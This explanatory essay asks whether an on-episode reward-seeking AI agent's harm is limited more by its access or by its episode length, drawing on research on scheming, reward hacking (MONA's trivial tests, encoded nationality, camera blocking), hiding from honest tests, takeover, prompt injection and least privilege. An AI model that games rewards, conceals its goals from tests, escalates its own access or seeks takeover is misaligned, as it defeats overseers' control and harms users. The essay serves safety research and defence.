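# What limits the harm a single-episode AI agent can do: its access or its running time

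## Agents that seek reward within a single episode

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Developers train many such agents by reward, and some AI safety researchers think that an agent trained this way could come to want the reward itself. The narrowest version of that worry is an *on-episode reward seeker*, an agent whose final goal is a high reward on its current training episode and which doesn't care what happens afterwards. Researchers tend to regard such an agent as less dangerous than one with long-range plans, partly because episodes end, often quite soon. How much this limits the danger depends on what the agent could do before the episode ends.

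### Reward and reinforcement in a coding task

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by scoring its attempts at a task. Suppose a software library misreads dates written in the European order, and the agent's task is to fix it. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, describe a typical arrangement. The agent receives a description of the bug, a copy of the code, and tools for running commands, editing files and submitting the result. It takes one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next, until it submits or reaches a step limit. Automatic tests then check whether the bug is fixed and whether the change has broken anything else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe for training software engineering agents, but they want to replace it because it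 treats a nearly correct patch the same as a useless one.

The learning comes afterwards. In the method that Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, build on, the model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm scores each attempt against the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar{R}$ is the group's average. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This adjustment, called reinforcement,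 applies to the attempt as a whole, so the action that found the faulty line is reinforced as much as one that listed a directory. An *episode* is the stretch of activity that shares one reward, in this case everything from reading the bug report to submitting the patch.

None of this shows what the model wants, if it wants anything. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, a long report on whether AIs will fake good behavior during training, stresses that reinforcement makes rewarded actions more likely but leaves open which internal goals, if any, produce them. Still, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, gives a reason to think the model may want reward in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Training strengthens whichever patterns of computation lead to rewarded behavior. Suppose one of the tests for the date bug is wrong. A model that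 wants only correct code will fail that test and lose the reward, while a model that wants the reward will work out how to pass the test and do so. Wherever the scoring has flaws, reward-seeking scores at least as well as the motive the developers intended, and sometimes better.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also provide some direct evidence of reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took several snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each snapshot on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader (whatever assigns the score) rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the documents implied the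 reverse. The difference in how often the two copies use that style measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the other authority's. This difference trended upward from early to late snapshots, while the differences in comparisons between authorities other than the grader stayed small. In one case, a late snapshot was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 after finding stray metadata indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers.

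These results do not isolate on-episode reward seekers. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and their measurement cannot separate the two cases.

### How long an episode is

The boundaries of an episode are not always as obvious as they look in the coding task, and Carlsmith distinguishes two senses of the word that are often confused. The *intuitive episode* is whatever natural unit the developers have decided to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pressures the model to optimize. Its length depends on which consequences of an action can affect how the weights are adjusted. If a training run lasts from January 1 to July 1, no consequence that arrives more than six months after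 an action can affect training, so the incentivized episode can last at most six months. If the training process counts the gold coins a model has collected ten minutes after it acts, and nothing later, the incentivized episode is ten minutes.

A toy case from Carlsmith shows that what developers call an episode can differ in length from the period over which training encourages an agent to seek reward. Each day an agent can take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developers call each day an episode. Simple policy-gradient methods, which include the method in the coding example, learn to take the point because each day's adjustment gives no credit for giving the day before. Another algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the reward that each action tends to bring. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses, it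 sometimes learned to give on almost 90% of days. Carlsmith's tentative explanation is that an agent that usually gives also usually starts the day with a gift from its predecessor, so giving gets a high average reward. In those cases the developers' one-day label was wrong, because training encouraged an action whose reward arrived the next day.

Selecting among trained agents can also lengthen the incentivized episode. If developers train a thousand game-playing agents over a hundred games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favor agents that sacrifice early games to do better in later ones.

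A single conversation can also contain more than one episode. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay, Mallen defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. Some developers have a model do a task and then confess to any cheating, with a separate reward for the honesty of the confession. Mallen treats the task and the confession as two episodes, and several transcripts that jointly determine one reward as a single episode. For an agent that gets one reward at the end of each task, his definition and Carlsmith's will usually identify the same episode, but someone has to look at the training process to be sure.

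A model trained with a short incentivized episode may still learn long-range goals. A model rewarded for the coins it gathers in ten minutes might learn to want coins forever, because that goal did just as well in training. Developers might also encourage long-range goals on purpose, for example by rewarding a business agent today for decisions that look good for next year's profits. One reader of Carlsmith's post objected on these grounds that the whole concept is confused, because although only events within the episode can do the incentivizing, they may incentivize concern for more than the episode. Carlsmith concedes that such cases are awkward for his definition but still classes the resulting goals as reaching beyond the episode. The objection seems correct, and it means that an episode's length does not by itself establish how far ahead the agent looks, so the claim that an agent cares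 only about the episode is a separate hypothesis.

### Reward seekers, schemers and fitness-seekers

Carlsmith compares the on-episode reward seeker to an engineer who simply values good performance reviews. The engineer designs good widgets as long as they earn good reviews, but would be just as willing to falsify the review form. An AI's equivalent of the review is the *reward process*, meaning everything that determines the reward it receives, including graders, human raters, code and stored records. Different reward seekers might care about different parts of that process, such as a human rater's opinion or a number in a database.

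A *schemer* also performs well in training, but it does so because it expects this to help it gain power later, for itself or for other AIs, to pursue goals that extend beyond the episode. While both are fixing the date bug, the schemer and the on-episode reward seeker may be indistinguishable. Developers can tell them apart with what researchers call an honest test, in which they place the agent in an isolated environment and truthfully tell it that it controls its own reward. An on-episode reward seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that the developers will then refuse to deploy the model, because deployment lies outside the episode. A schemer has a reason to leave the reward alone to avoid revealing itself. The test works only if the agent believes the developers, and Mallen thinks it may well not.

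The *beyond-episode reward seeker* falls between these two. It wants reward beyond the current episode, for instance for every copy of the model that shares its weights. In the coding task it might use a few actions to leave hints for later attempts, which an on-episode reward seeker would consider wasted effort. An agent that wants reward over all future time has most of the schemer's reasons to seek lasting power, even though its goal sounds almost the same as the on-episode reward seeker's. Carlsmith classes it as a schemer if it plays along in training to gain that power.

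Mallen places the on-episode reward seeker in a wider family, the *fitness-seekers*. The idea is easiest to see as a chain of causes. An agent's actions earn reward, reward leads to reinforcement, and reinforcement decides which tendencies will be at work in the model that the company deploys. Fitness-seekers want something at or shortly before that last link. Schemers want something that comes after it. Besides the on-episode reward seeker, Redwood Research describes two main members of the family:

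- The *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the reinforcement of the action it is taking now. In reinforcement learning that depends on the action's return, the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later ones usually discounted: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ When the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action in the episode has the same return, and this agent behaves exactly like an on-episode reward seeker.
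- The *deployment influence seeker* wants to be the one doing the work once the company deploys the model, and will give up reward to get there. It would therefore hide in an honest test, much as a schemer would, although it typically cares about a shorter stretch of the future.

These are idealized types, and Mallen expects real models to mix them. A reward seeker with even a slight interest in long-term power might undermine its developers when it can do so without giving up much reward.

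### How likely each kind of reward seeker is

In March 2026 Anders Cairns Woodruff and Mallen put tentative numbers on the choice between the two scopes of reward. For models deployed in the near future, they gave 55% to on-episode reward seekers and 45% to beyond-episode ones. They split the 45% into 25% for models that guard their goals, which means behaving in training so that training leaves those goals alone, and 20% for models that do not. All of these percentages assume that the model is a reward seeker to begin with; they are no guide to how likely that is. (Carlsmith's own figure of roughly 25% for scheming rests on a different assumption, namely that developers train a goal-directed model that understands its situation by ordinary methods, so the two estimates cannot be added or compared directly.)

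The case for expecting on-episode reward seekers rests largely on episodes that affect one another. In the confession set-up, a beyond-episode reward seeker that has cheated might keep quiet for fear that the developers will close the loophole for later copies. It then forfeits the reward for confessing, so training pushes against the motive that kept it quiet. A model could escape this pressure by protecting its goals from training, but Woodruff and Mallen doubt near-future models will do that very well. They also think a model's idea of what counts as "itself" is easy to reshape, so a small adjustment could narrow its concern from all copies to the present one.

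However, most current training keeps episodes separate. In that setting, the two kinds of reward seeker behave the same way, so training favors neither. Pretraining text also tends to describe an AI as a single entity with one name, which may lead a model to identify with all its copies from the start.

The numbers are judgments unsupported by measurement. Even if they are right, any argument that relies on the episode ending fails to cover nearly half of all reward seekers. An on-episode agent could also change once it is at work. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026), Mallen worries that one copy could pick up an ambitious goal partway through deployment and pass it to others through shared memory or context.

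### Counting duration

A short episode may be short in clock time, in actions, or in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Song and colleagues use both tokens and actions, discarding training examples longer than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, where a turn is one action and the response to it. Most of the coding tasks their models solved took between 20 and 60 turns.

The number of actions in an episode is a poor guide to its running time, since one action can start a computation that runs all night and a fast model can take dozens of actions in a few minutes. Mallen accordingly separates a claim about what an agent can do, that one with few actions will find it hard to seize control, from a claim about what it wants, that it may not care what happens years from now. Actions are the more useful unit for the first claim, so duration below means the number of actions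 in an episode, except where a unit of time or tokens appears. This measure is imperfect because an action in the experiments of Su and colleagues can be a block of code, which might hold one instruction or a loop that repeats an instruction a thousand times.

Carlsmith's reassurance is that on-episode reward seekers have no incentive to join a plan whose benefits come only after the episode, so it depends on how long the episode lasts. Mallen also considers the size of an episode, but for agents with "dangerous affordances", or ways to affect the world. He argues that an agent that gets its reward after building a single training environment is unlikely to have disempowered anyone by then, whereas one that treats its whole deployment as a single episode might find takeover a workable way to secure its reward. That comparison changes the length of the episode. One could also hold the length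 at forty actions and change what the agent can reach, from a sealed copy of the date library to the company's live servers and its bank account. The question is whether access or duration does more to limit the harm that an on-episode reward seeker can do.

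## The argument that short episodes limit harm

Carlsmith illustrates the argument for short episodes with an example. Suppose that no AI could take over from humans or seize control of the reward process for at least six months. An on-episode reward seeker with a three-month episode then has no incentive to work toward either, since nothing that happens after the episode can raise its reward. A schemer, by contrast, would be aiming at takeover from the start. If the reward seeker found evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover, and could earn reward by showing it to the developers, it would do so.

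### The premises

The reasoning has four premises:

1. The agent wants reward on its current episode and nothing else.
2. Such an agent works toward a harmful outcome only if doing so raises its reward.
3. The outcome can raise its reward only if it pays off before the episode ends.
4. In a short episode, no seriously harmful outcome can pay off in time.

If all four premises hold, a short episode removes the agent's reason to try. The first premise is a hypothesis about motives, and the second and third almost follow from the definition of an on-episode reward seeker. The fourth is an empirical claim, and Carlsmith is cautious about it. When a critic argued that an agent seeking good ratings might one day seize its real human raters, Carlsmith replied that such agents do have dangerous incentives but may be unable to get control of the reward process in time if episodes are fairly short.

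Carlsmith's second reason for thinking that short horizons help is that they tend to limit an AI's ambition. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all of space and time can always use more power, but one that wants three to five paperclips by five o'clock today can get more than 99% of what it wants without doing anything destructive. Carlsmith admits that modest goals can still lead to grabbing resources, as when an agent uses enormous amounts of computing power to check a math problem over and over. He still expects on-episode reward seekers to be less ambitious than schemers in general.

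Both reasons weaken as the episode gets longer. In Carlsmith's month-long case, the agent has an incentive to join any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would bring it reward within the month. If the developers would shut it down halfway through on discovering this, it also has an incentive to look harmless until then, which makes it more like a schemer. As he points out, a month is still very different from a trillion years, and no training process on Earth can directly penalize a model for neglecting distant galaxies. But he suspects that longer episodes make goals that extend beyond the episode somewhat more likely, because they give a model practice in thinking about distant consequences, though he calls part of this intuition hazy. If he is right, lengthening the episode weakens the first premise as well as the fourth.

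### Few actions and a short payoff window

Mallen's version of the argument measures episodes in actions instead of months. In Redwood Research's essay on the risks from fitness-seekers, he writes that takeover isn't a very viable way to get reward in an episode with few actions, because "it's hard to take over in a small number of actions." This is plausible, though he offers little argument for it. An agent that wanted to disempower its developers would presumably have to find out how they monitor it, get resources they don't control, and keep them from reversing what it had done. Each of these steps could take many actions and gives the developers a chance to notice.

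Mallen therefore recommends that developers assign smaller tasks to reduce the risk. Instead of asking one agent to advance the frontier of AI, a company could ask many agents to each improve one aspect of training with a small part of the budget. These agents would be selfish with respect to one another, since none gains from another's reward. The company would find it harder to coordinate the work, much as a large bureaucracy does.

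The same reasoning applies to ordinary training with no special precautions. An agent has reason to gather power secretly only if doing so helps it within the incentivized episode, and it probably won't help when the episode is a single coding task. However, incentivized episodes are likely to get longer. Much of the most valuable work takes months and is hard to divide, which gives companies a reason to reward agents for results that take a year or more to arrive.

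Carlsmith describes a practical obstacle to that. A developer who wants to train on year-long episodes has to wait a year for each reward. The wait may push developers back toward short episodes and rewards for decisions that merely look good for the long term, and such rewards risk giving the agent long-range goals. Training on live work could also lengthen the episode. Mallen thinks that if developers score each action by its estimated contribution to a whole deployment's success, the agent might come to treat the deployment as one episode and coordinate all its actions within it.

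### Experiments with a shortened horizon

The best experimental support for the argument comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper about *reward hacking*, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. The paper separates hacks that need only one undesired action from *multi-step* hacks, which need at least two steps. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval," is a training method meant to prevent multi-step hacks.

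Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its whole return, up to the last step $T$. MONA credits it only with its immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval score $r^A$, which is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will turn out to be:

$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_i} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^{j-i} r_j\right] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_i} \left(r^I_i + r^A_i\right)$$

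In effect, each step becomes its own episode. The agent can still learn to do things that are useful later, but only if the overseer can foresee their usefulness.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a simple theorem about the agent's incentives under the two objectives. An agent has an incentive to control some part of the world only if a causal path runs from its action through that part to something it is optimizing. Under ordinary training, such paths run through every later state and reward. Under MONA they stop at the current step, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a hack for later. The theorem covers only incentives, and an agent might still carry out the first half of a hack because that half happens to look good on its own.

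The researchers then trained agents with ordinary training and with MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, an agent under ordinary training had learned to exploit this. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward but did better on good, held-back tests.

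In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow predicted the rewarded answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher than this by hiding nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Swapping the nationalities made these agents' scores collapse but did not affect the MONA agents, whose scores stayed at about 0.4.

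The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step, with a limit of 50 steps. A camera is meant to end the episode when the first box goes in, but the agent can block its view with one box and then push both into the hole. The researchers varied how many future steps the training took into account. The agent never learned to block the camera when this horizon was one step, but did so increasingly often as the horizon lengthened. MONA also removed the habit from an agent that initially blocked the camera every time, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

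Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives exact rates from data the original team released. Agents under ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA agents. The MONA agents had ideal approval scores, which a real overseer couldn't supply, so Heath tried approval learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These new experiments were small pilots, mostly with a single run per setting and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the new runs add little support to the original result.

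The experiments are good evidence that shortening the horizon removes the incentive for hacks that take longer than the horizon. They can't be used to estimate how long real harm takes, because the researchers designed each environment to contain a hack with at least two steps. MONA doesn't help when a hack takes only one step. In the programming task, for instance, an agent could carry out the whole hack in its second step by writing code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer.

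Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and so they advise developers to make each step safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do something unacceptably dangerous. That might still allow long steps for a weak agent, but they think the limit could be severe for a strongly superhuman one, and nobody knows how severe. In a further experiment on the grid, they varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes it took, the longer the training horizon could be without producing the hack. The safe horizon therefore depended on the layout of the grid, which the researchers knew because they had built it. They note that developers in practice won't know how complicated the available hacks are.

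### How long the agent acts, cares and has effects

A "short-term" agent could be one that acts briefly, cares only about the near future, or has short-lived effects. An agent can be short-term in one of these senses but not the others.

A MONA agent on the grid acts for up to 50 steps, although its training rewards it for looking only one step ahead. In a variant of the loan experiment, the agent's part ended after one step, writing the summary, but its reward depended on what happened next. It still had training credit for only that step, but its approval score now came from letting a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision and checking the result. The agent therefore learned to influence that model, and nationality reappeared in the summaries.

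An agent's time horizon can also lengthen without anyone intending it. Carlsmith imagines a model that cares about its reward in a way that makes it want a number in a database never to be edited. The model's episode might last ten minutes, but it would need to protect the number indefinitely, and power would help it do so. Carlsmith considers such a model closely related to the on-episode reward seeker, and he warns developers against retroactively changing the rewards of old episodes, since this could teach a model to protect those rewards.

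An episode boundary limits how long the agent acts, if the developers really stop it there, and how far ahead the agent cares, if the first premise is true. It doesn't limit how long the effects last. Suppose the tests for the date bug read from a company's live customer records, and the agent has permission to delete those records. Deleting every record with a European date would make the failing test pass. If the agent does this, it collects its reward a minute later and the episode ends, but the records are still gone the next day, and permanently if there is no backup.

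This agent did not need to care about the future to do lasting damage. The third premise requires the *benefit* to the agent to arrive before the episode ends, but it doesn't require the damage to stop by then. The distinction may not matter much for a takeover, because an agent that takes over to secure its reward has to get fairly far before the takeover helps it. Carlsmith says that takeover is the kind of harm that worries him most, and his example is strongest for that case. It is much less reassuring about harms that are quick to cause and slow to repair.

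### The dependence on access

The fourth premise amounts to assuming that serious harm takes many actions, or at least a long time. Whether it does depends on what the agent can reach. In Carlsmith's example, seizing the reward process takes at least six months. In an honest test, the developers have already given the agent control of its own reward, so seizing the process could take a single command, even if the two agents were equally clever and their episodes equally long.

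Counting actions doesn't remove the difficulty, because two actions of the same kind can have very different effects. Farquhar and colleagues give an HTTP call, the kind of request a browser sends to a website, as one example of a natural step. Such a call might fetch a weather forecast if the agent has no special permissions, or send a payment if it has a company's banking credentials.

Limits on clock time have the same weakness. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence, makes the related point that an agent with a better way to reach its goals than seeking power might still seek power if it can do enough in each unit of time to pursue both.

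Mallen's recommendation to assign smaller tasks has a similar problem. The agents in his example get a narrower goal but also only a small part of the budget. If they turn out to be safer than one agent with the whole project, the smaller budget may be part of the reason. In the same essay, he says the danger of a direct takeover by fitness-seekers depends on their having "sufficient capabilities and affordances," which includes access as well as skill.

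Carlsmith, who gives the six-month example, also treats limiting access as a safeguard, separate from short episodes. He writes that an on-episode reward seeker will try to seize the reward process if given the opportunity, and that one tool developers have is "to not give it the opportunity." He adds that this works only if monitoring and security are strong enough for the AI in question and stay strong enough as AIs improve.

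A good argument for short episodes is that access is hard to limit. Farquhar and colleagues think confining agents to low-risk actions works mainly in well-understood settings, such as managing a data center within fixed bounds. Elsewhere there are usually many ways to achieve the same thing, and a developer who blocks one may overlook another. A limit of forty actions, by contrast, takes one line of code, and anyone can check that it holds. A developer who isn't sure what an agent can reach therefore has a reason to keep its episodes short, even if access matters more in principle.

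### Three strengths of the opposing claim

People who think access matters more than duration could mean several things, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

The most modest claim is that duration alone guarantees nothing. However short the episode, as long as the agent gets at least one action, there is some access that would let it do serious harm. The deleted customer records are enough to establish this, and the advice from Farquhar and colleagues about step size takes it for granted. It seems to me[...]

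## What counts as access: tools, credentials, money, compute and network connections

An agent's actions are easy to count, but there is no equally simple unit for what it can reach. One agent may have a password, another a company card, and a third the ability to run programs on someone's server. Researchers also use the same few terms for access in different senses, so the terms need careful definition.

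### Affordances and three kinds of capability

An *affordance* is a resource or opening in the environment through which an agent can affect the world, such as a tool or an internet connection. The psychologist James Gibson coined the noun in his 1979 chapter *The Theory of Affordances* to mean what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. He measured affordances relative to the animal, so a ledge at the right height for an adult to sit on may be too high for a child. Similarly, a database password is useless to a program that can't write a query.

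*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023), from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, centers its auditing scheme on affordances. The paper traces harm back through its causes. A system's effects on the world come from its behavior, which depends on the affordances available to it as well as on its capabilities and its propensities, or behavioral tendencies. Capabilities and propensities depend on the algorithms inside the model. These algorithms come from learning, which depends on computing power and training data. Decisions about training, deployment, security and governance shape the whole chain.

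This leads Sharkey and colleagues to distinguish three senses of capability:

- *Absolute capabilities* are the behaviors a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage still has the absolute capability to chat.
- *Contextual capabilities* are the behaviors it could exhibit right now, with the affordances it has. A model that knows how to browse the web but has no internet connection can't browse in this sense.
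- *Reachable capabilities* also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from where it is. In the paper's example, GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator.

Each set contains the one before it, except that the order by size runs from contextual to reachable to absolute:

$$C_{\text{contextual}} \subseteq C_{\text{reachable}} \subseteq C_{\text{absolute}}$$

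Giving a system more affordances enlarges the first two sets but does not change its absolute capabilities. Below, "capability" on its own means absolute capability.

Sharkey and colleagues set no deadline for what a system could "eventually" obtain, but an on-episode reward seeker has only the actions left in its episode. An agent's *reachable outcomes* therefore always depend on a given number of actions. If getting into a payroll system and changing a salary takes sixty actions, that outcome is out of reach in an episode of forty, even though the agent has the reachable capability to bring it about.

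Sharkey and colleagues argue that the distinction between training and deployment matters for risk only because it roughly tracks affordances. A model that learns to predict a fixed collection of text can affect almost nothing during training, but one that learns by interacting with an environment needs some affordances, which may be extensive even before deployment if that environment is the real world. On-episode reward seekers care about precisely the episodes that developers use for training, so the access developers grant during training deserves as much attention as the access they grant to a finished product.

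Capability and access are defined separately, but in practice a system's capability may affect its access. Sharkey and colleagues expect very capable systems to be more attractive to thieves and better able to copy themselves out of a developer's computers. Theft or self-copying could give a system affordances that nobody intended it to have. Varying only an agent's access therefore gives the clearest comparison when the agent can't do much to change that access itself.

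### Deployment context, permissions and least privilege

Having an affordance is different from having authority to use it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, build on this difference in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, which is about keeping people able to direct and stop AI systems. They note that researchers don't agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. They therefore concentrate on three things outside the model that people can change today:

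- The *deployment context* is the system's use case together with the environment where it works. A system that transcribes old documents for an army poses different risks from one that helps the same army choose targets.
- *Affordances* have the same meaning as in the earlier Apollo paper.
- *Permissions* are the authorizations a system has to exercise its capabilities through its affordances. A system might be able to open a social media site and read posts but have no permission to publish any. It might also have permission to publish but no way to open the site.

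Stix and colleagues recommend first deciding whether the deployment context is high-stakes, meaning that a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before anyone had time to respond. They suggest treating critical infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as high-stakes. In either case, the deployer should look for failures that could spread through connected systems, for instance by having a team try to provoke them. They would rule out some uses altogether, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

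The deployer should next ask whether the task requires each affordance. If it does, the deployer should work out every action the affordance makes possible, consider what could go wrong, and use permissions to narrow the affordance. Permissions should follow the principle of *least privilege*, a long-standing rule in computer security that a user or program gets only the authority it needs for its task. The deployer also has to weigh the convenience of each permission against the loss of human oversight, and account for the possibility that a future system could manipulate people into granting it more permissions.

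The playbook applies these steps to an assistant that manages someone's email. The first proposal gives it the mail system, the user's calendar, the internet and the user's files, with permission to read, send and delete emails and to download attachments. The assistant doesn't need the internet, because the user can supply any missing information. It doesn't need to delete emails either, since archiving tidies the inbox just as well and the user can recover archived emails. Its file access can be limited to one folder that only the user can fill, and its calendar access to blocks of free and busy time. The user might also have to approve each email before the assistant sends it.

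These changes don't shorten the assistant's episodes. But if the mail system enforces them, an assistant that would gain from deleting the user's email can't do so directly, however many actions it has left. This is the best argument for treating access as the more basic limit.

In the playbook, Stix and colleagues argue from reasoning and examples, and do not estimate how much risk such restrictions remove. They also doubt that the approach will work indefinitely. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions, because restrictions make a system less useful, and they think a much more advanced system might get around them.

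Other writers use these terms differently. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose the Agentic Risk and Capability framework to help organizations govern AI agents. They define a capability as an action that a system can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has, such as running code. This is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call a contextual capability. They define affordances as the system's components and design, including the language model itself.

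Khoo and colleagues classify systems by action instead of by tool because many search tools do nearly the same thing, while a single connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, can let an agent both read proposed changes and commit new code. The number of tools an agent has is therefore a poor measure of its access.

### The five kinds of access

Tools, credentials, money, compute and network connections overlap, and an online purchase might involve all of them, but they are worth separating because people limit them in different ways. How much harm an agent can do in a short episode depends on what one action can do with each, whether anyone can undo it, whether the effect outlasts the episode, and what the upper limit is.

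A *tool* is an interface through which an agent acts, such as a file editor or an email program. What one action can do depends on the operations the tool offers. Archiving an email is easy to reverse, deleting it permanently may not be, and nobody can unsend a message that the recipient has read. An action's effects outlast the episode if it changes something lasting, such as a company's main copy of its code rather than a temporary copy. An agent can use a tool only for the operations it accepts, and only on the files or records it can reach, so a file editor confined to one folder is fairly easy to assess. A tool that runs arbitrary code is much harder to assess, because the code can do anything that the rest of the machine's access allows. Stix and colleagues add that an agent with permission to run such code can do so without its overseer knowing.

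A *credential* is a password, key or token that a computer system accepts as proof of authority. With one action, the agent can do anything that the credential's account allows in one step. The credential's scope, meaning the operations and records it covers, therefore determines the most harm the agent can do with it. In the date-bug case, a read-only credential would have let the tests run but blocked the deletion of the customer records. An expiry date also helps, but it doesn't limit what the agent does before then. The owner can usually revoke a credential in seconds, but this doesn't restore deleted records.

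Credentials that can create further access are especially hard to limit. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent able to create cloud accounts and manage credentials could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. The scope of the original credential then no longer shows how much access the agent could gain. Any account it creates also outlasts the episode and may keep working until somebody notices it.

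A limit on *money* is easier to state, but its effect depends on whether it applies to each payment or to the total. An agent limited to $50 per payment can spend $2,000 in forty payments, while one limited to $50 in total can't spend more than that however long the episode lasts. A card company can reverse some payments, but a cryptocurrency transfer is usually final, so the loss remains after the episode ends. Spending limits can also fail to cover commitments to pay later. Khoo and colleagues define business transactions to include exchanges of commitments as well as money, and an agent authorized to accept contracts could commit a company to paying far more than the agent itself could spend.

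*Compute*, or computing power, does little harm by itself. It mostly multiplies what an agent can do with its other access, since one command can start a thousand copies of a program that each send requests. Sharkey and colleagues include creating new instances of an AI system among the actions for which developers could require human permission. An operator can stop a running job but can't recover the computing time or undo what the job has already sent or deleted. A job may also keep running after the episode that started it, so developers who want everything to end with the episode must shut down the agent's processes as well as the agent. Developers usually limit compute with a quota, which needs to cover running time as well as the number of processors, or a small job could run for a month.

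A *network connection* lets an agent exchange data with other computers. One request might look up a date format or upload a file of customer records, and once a stranger has copied the file, nobody can reliably get it back. Incoming data can also be harmful. Khoo and colleagues describe malicious websites that can carry out *prompt injection*, in which text on a page gives the agent instructions that its user never intended. If this works, an outsider directs how the agent uses its access, and the outsider's plans may extend far beyond the episode, so the agent's own lack of interest in the future offers little protection.

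The harm an agent can do through a network connection is limited by which hosts, or computers, it can contact and what each host accepts. Even a short list of hosts can allow a lot. For example, a site that hosts software packages may let visitors publish packages as well as download them. An agent that can contact only that site might still affect thousands of other computers if it also has a credential for publishing.

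### Three hard cases

An agent that has no tools and only answers questions can still cause harm through people who have the access it lacks. For example, an administrator might follow its advice and wipe a database. Gibson thought that other people provide the richest affordances, and Sharkey and colleagues count a monitor and the people looking at it among the interfaces that can receive a system's output. They also imagine a dangerous system that can only talk to researchers through a terminal. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate the researchers into connecting it to the internet.

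The channel to the administrator should therefore count as an affordance. The access it gives the agent is better measured by what she would actually do on the agent's advice than by everything she is able to do, because she can refuse, check the advice or ask a colleague. If we counted everything users are able to do, every chatbot would have the combined access of all its users, and the concept would no longer distinguish one system from another. Timing also matters, because she may not act until days after the episode ends.

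A developer may leave a password in a file that the agent was never authorized to use. If the agent can open the file and the password works, the agent can use it to affect the world, so the password is an affordance without a permission. In the terms of Sharkey and colleagues, whatever the password unlocks is a reachable capability before the agent reads the file and a contextual one afterwards, and reading the file may take a single action. A developer who lists only the credentials that the company issued to the agent will underestimate its access, and cutting the episode from a hundred actions to forty would do very little to make up for that.

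A tool that an agent is forbidden to use still counts as access unless something blocks its use. If the server rejects every forbidden request, the prohibition reduces what the agent can do. If the prohibition is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the tool still works and the developer is relying on the agent's motives. An on-episode reward seeker has a reason to obey that sentence only if disobeying would reduce its reward, so an estimate of the outcomes it can reach has to treat the tool as usable.

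The playbook's definition of a permission doesn't specify whether a prohibition is technically enforced or is only a rule. In the social media example, the site might reject the agent's post, or it might accept the post even though posting breaks a rule. Human approval can also be enforced by software or required only by a rule. If the mail program holds each message until the user clicks a button, the agent can't send anything alone, but the protection depends on how carefully the user checks what she is approving.

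### Affordances in the EU Code of Practice

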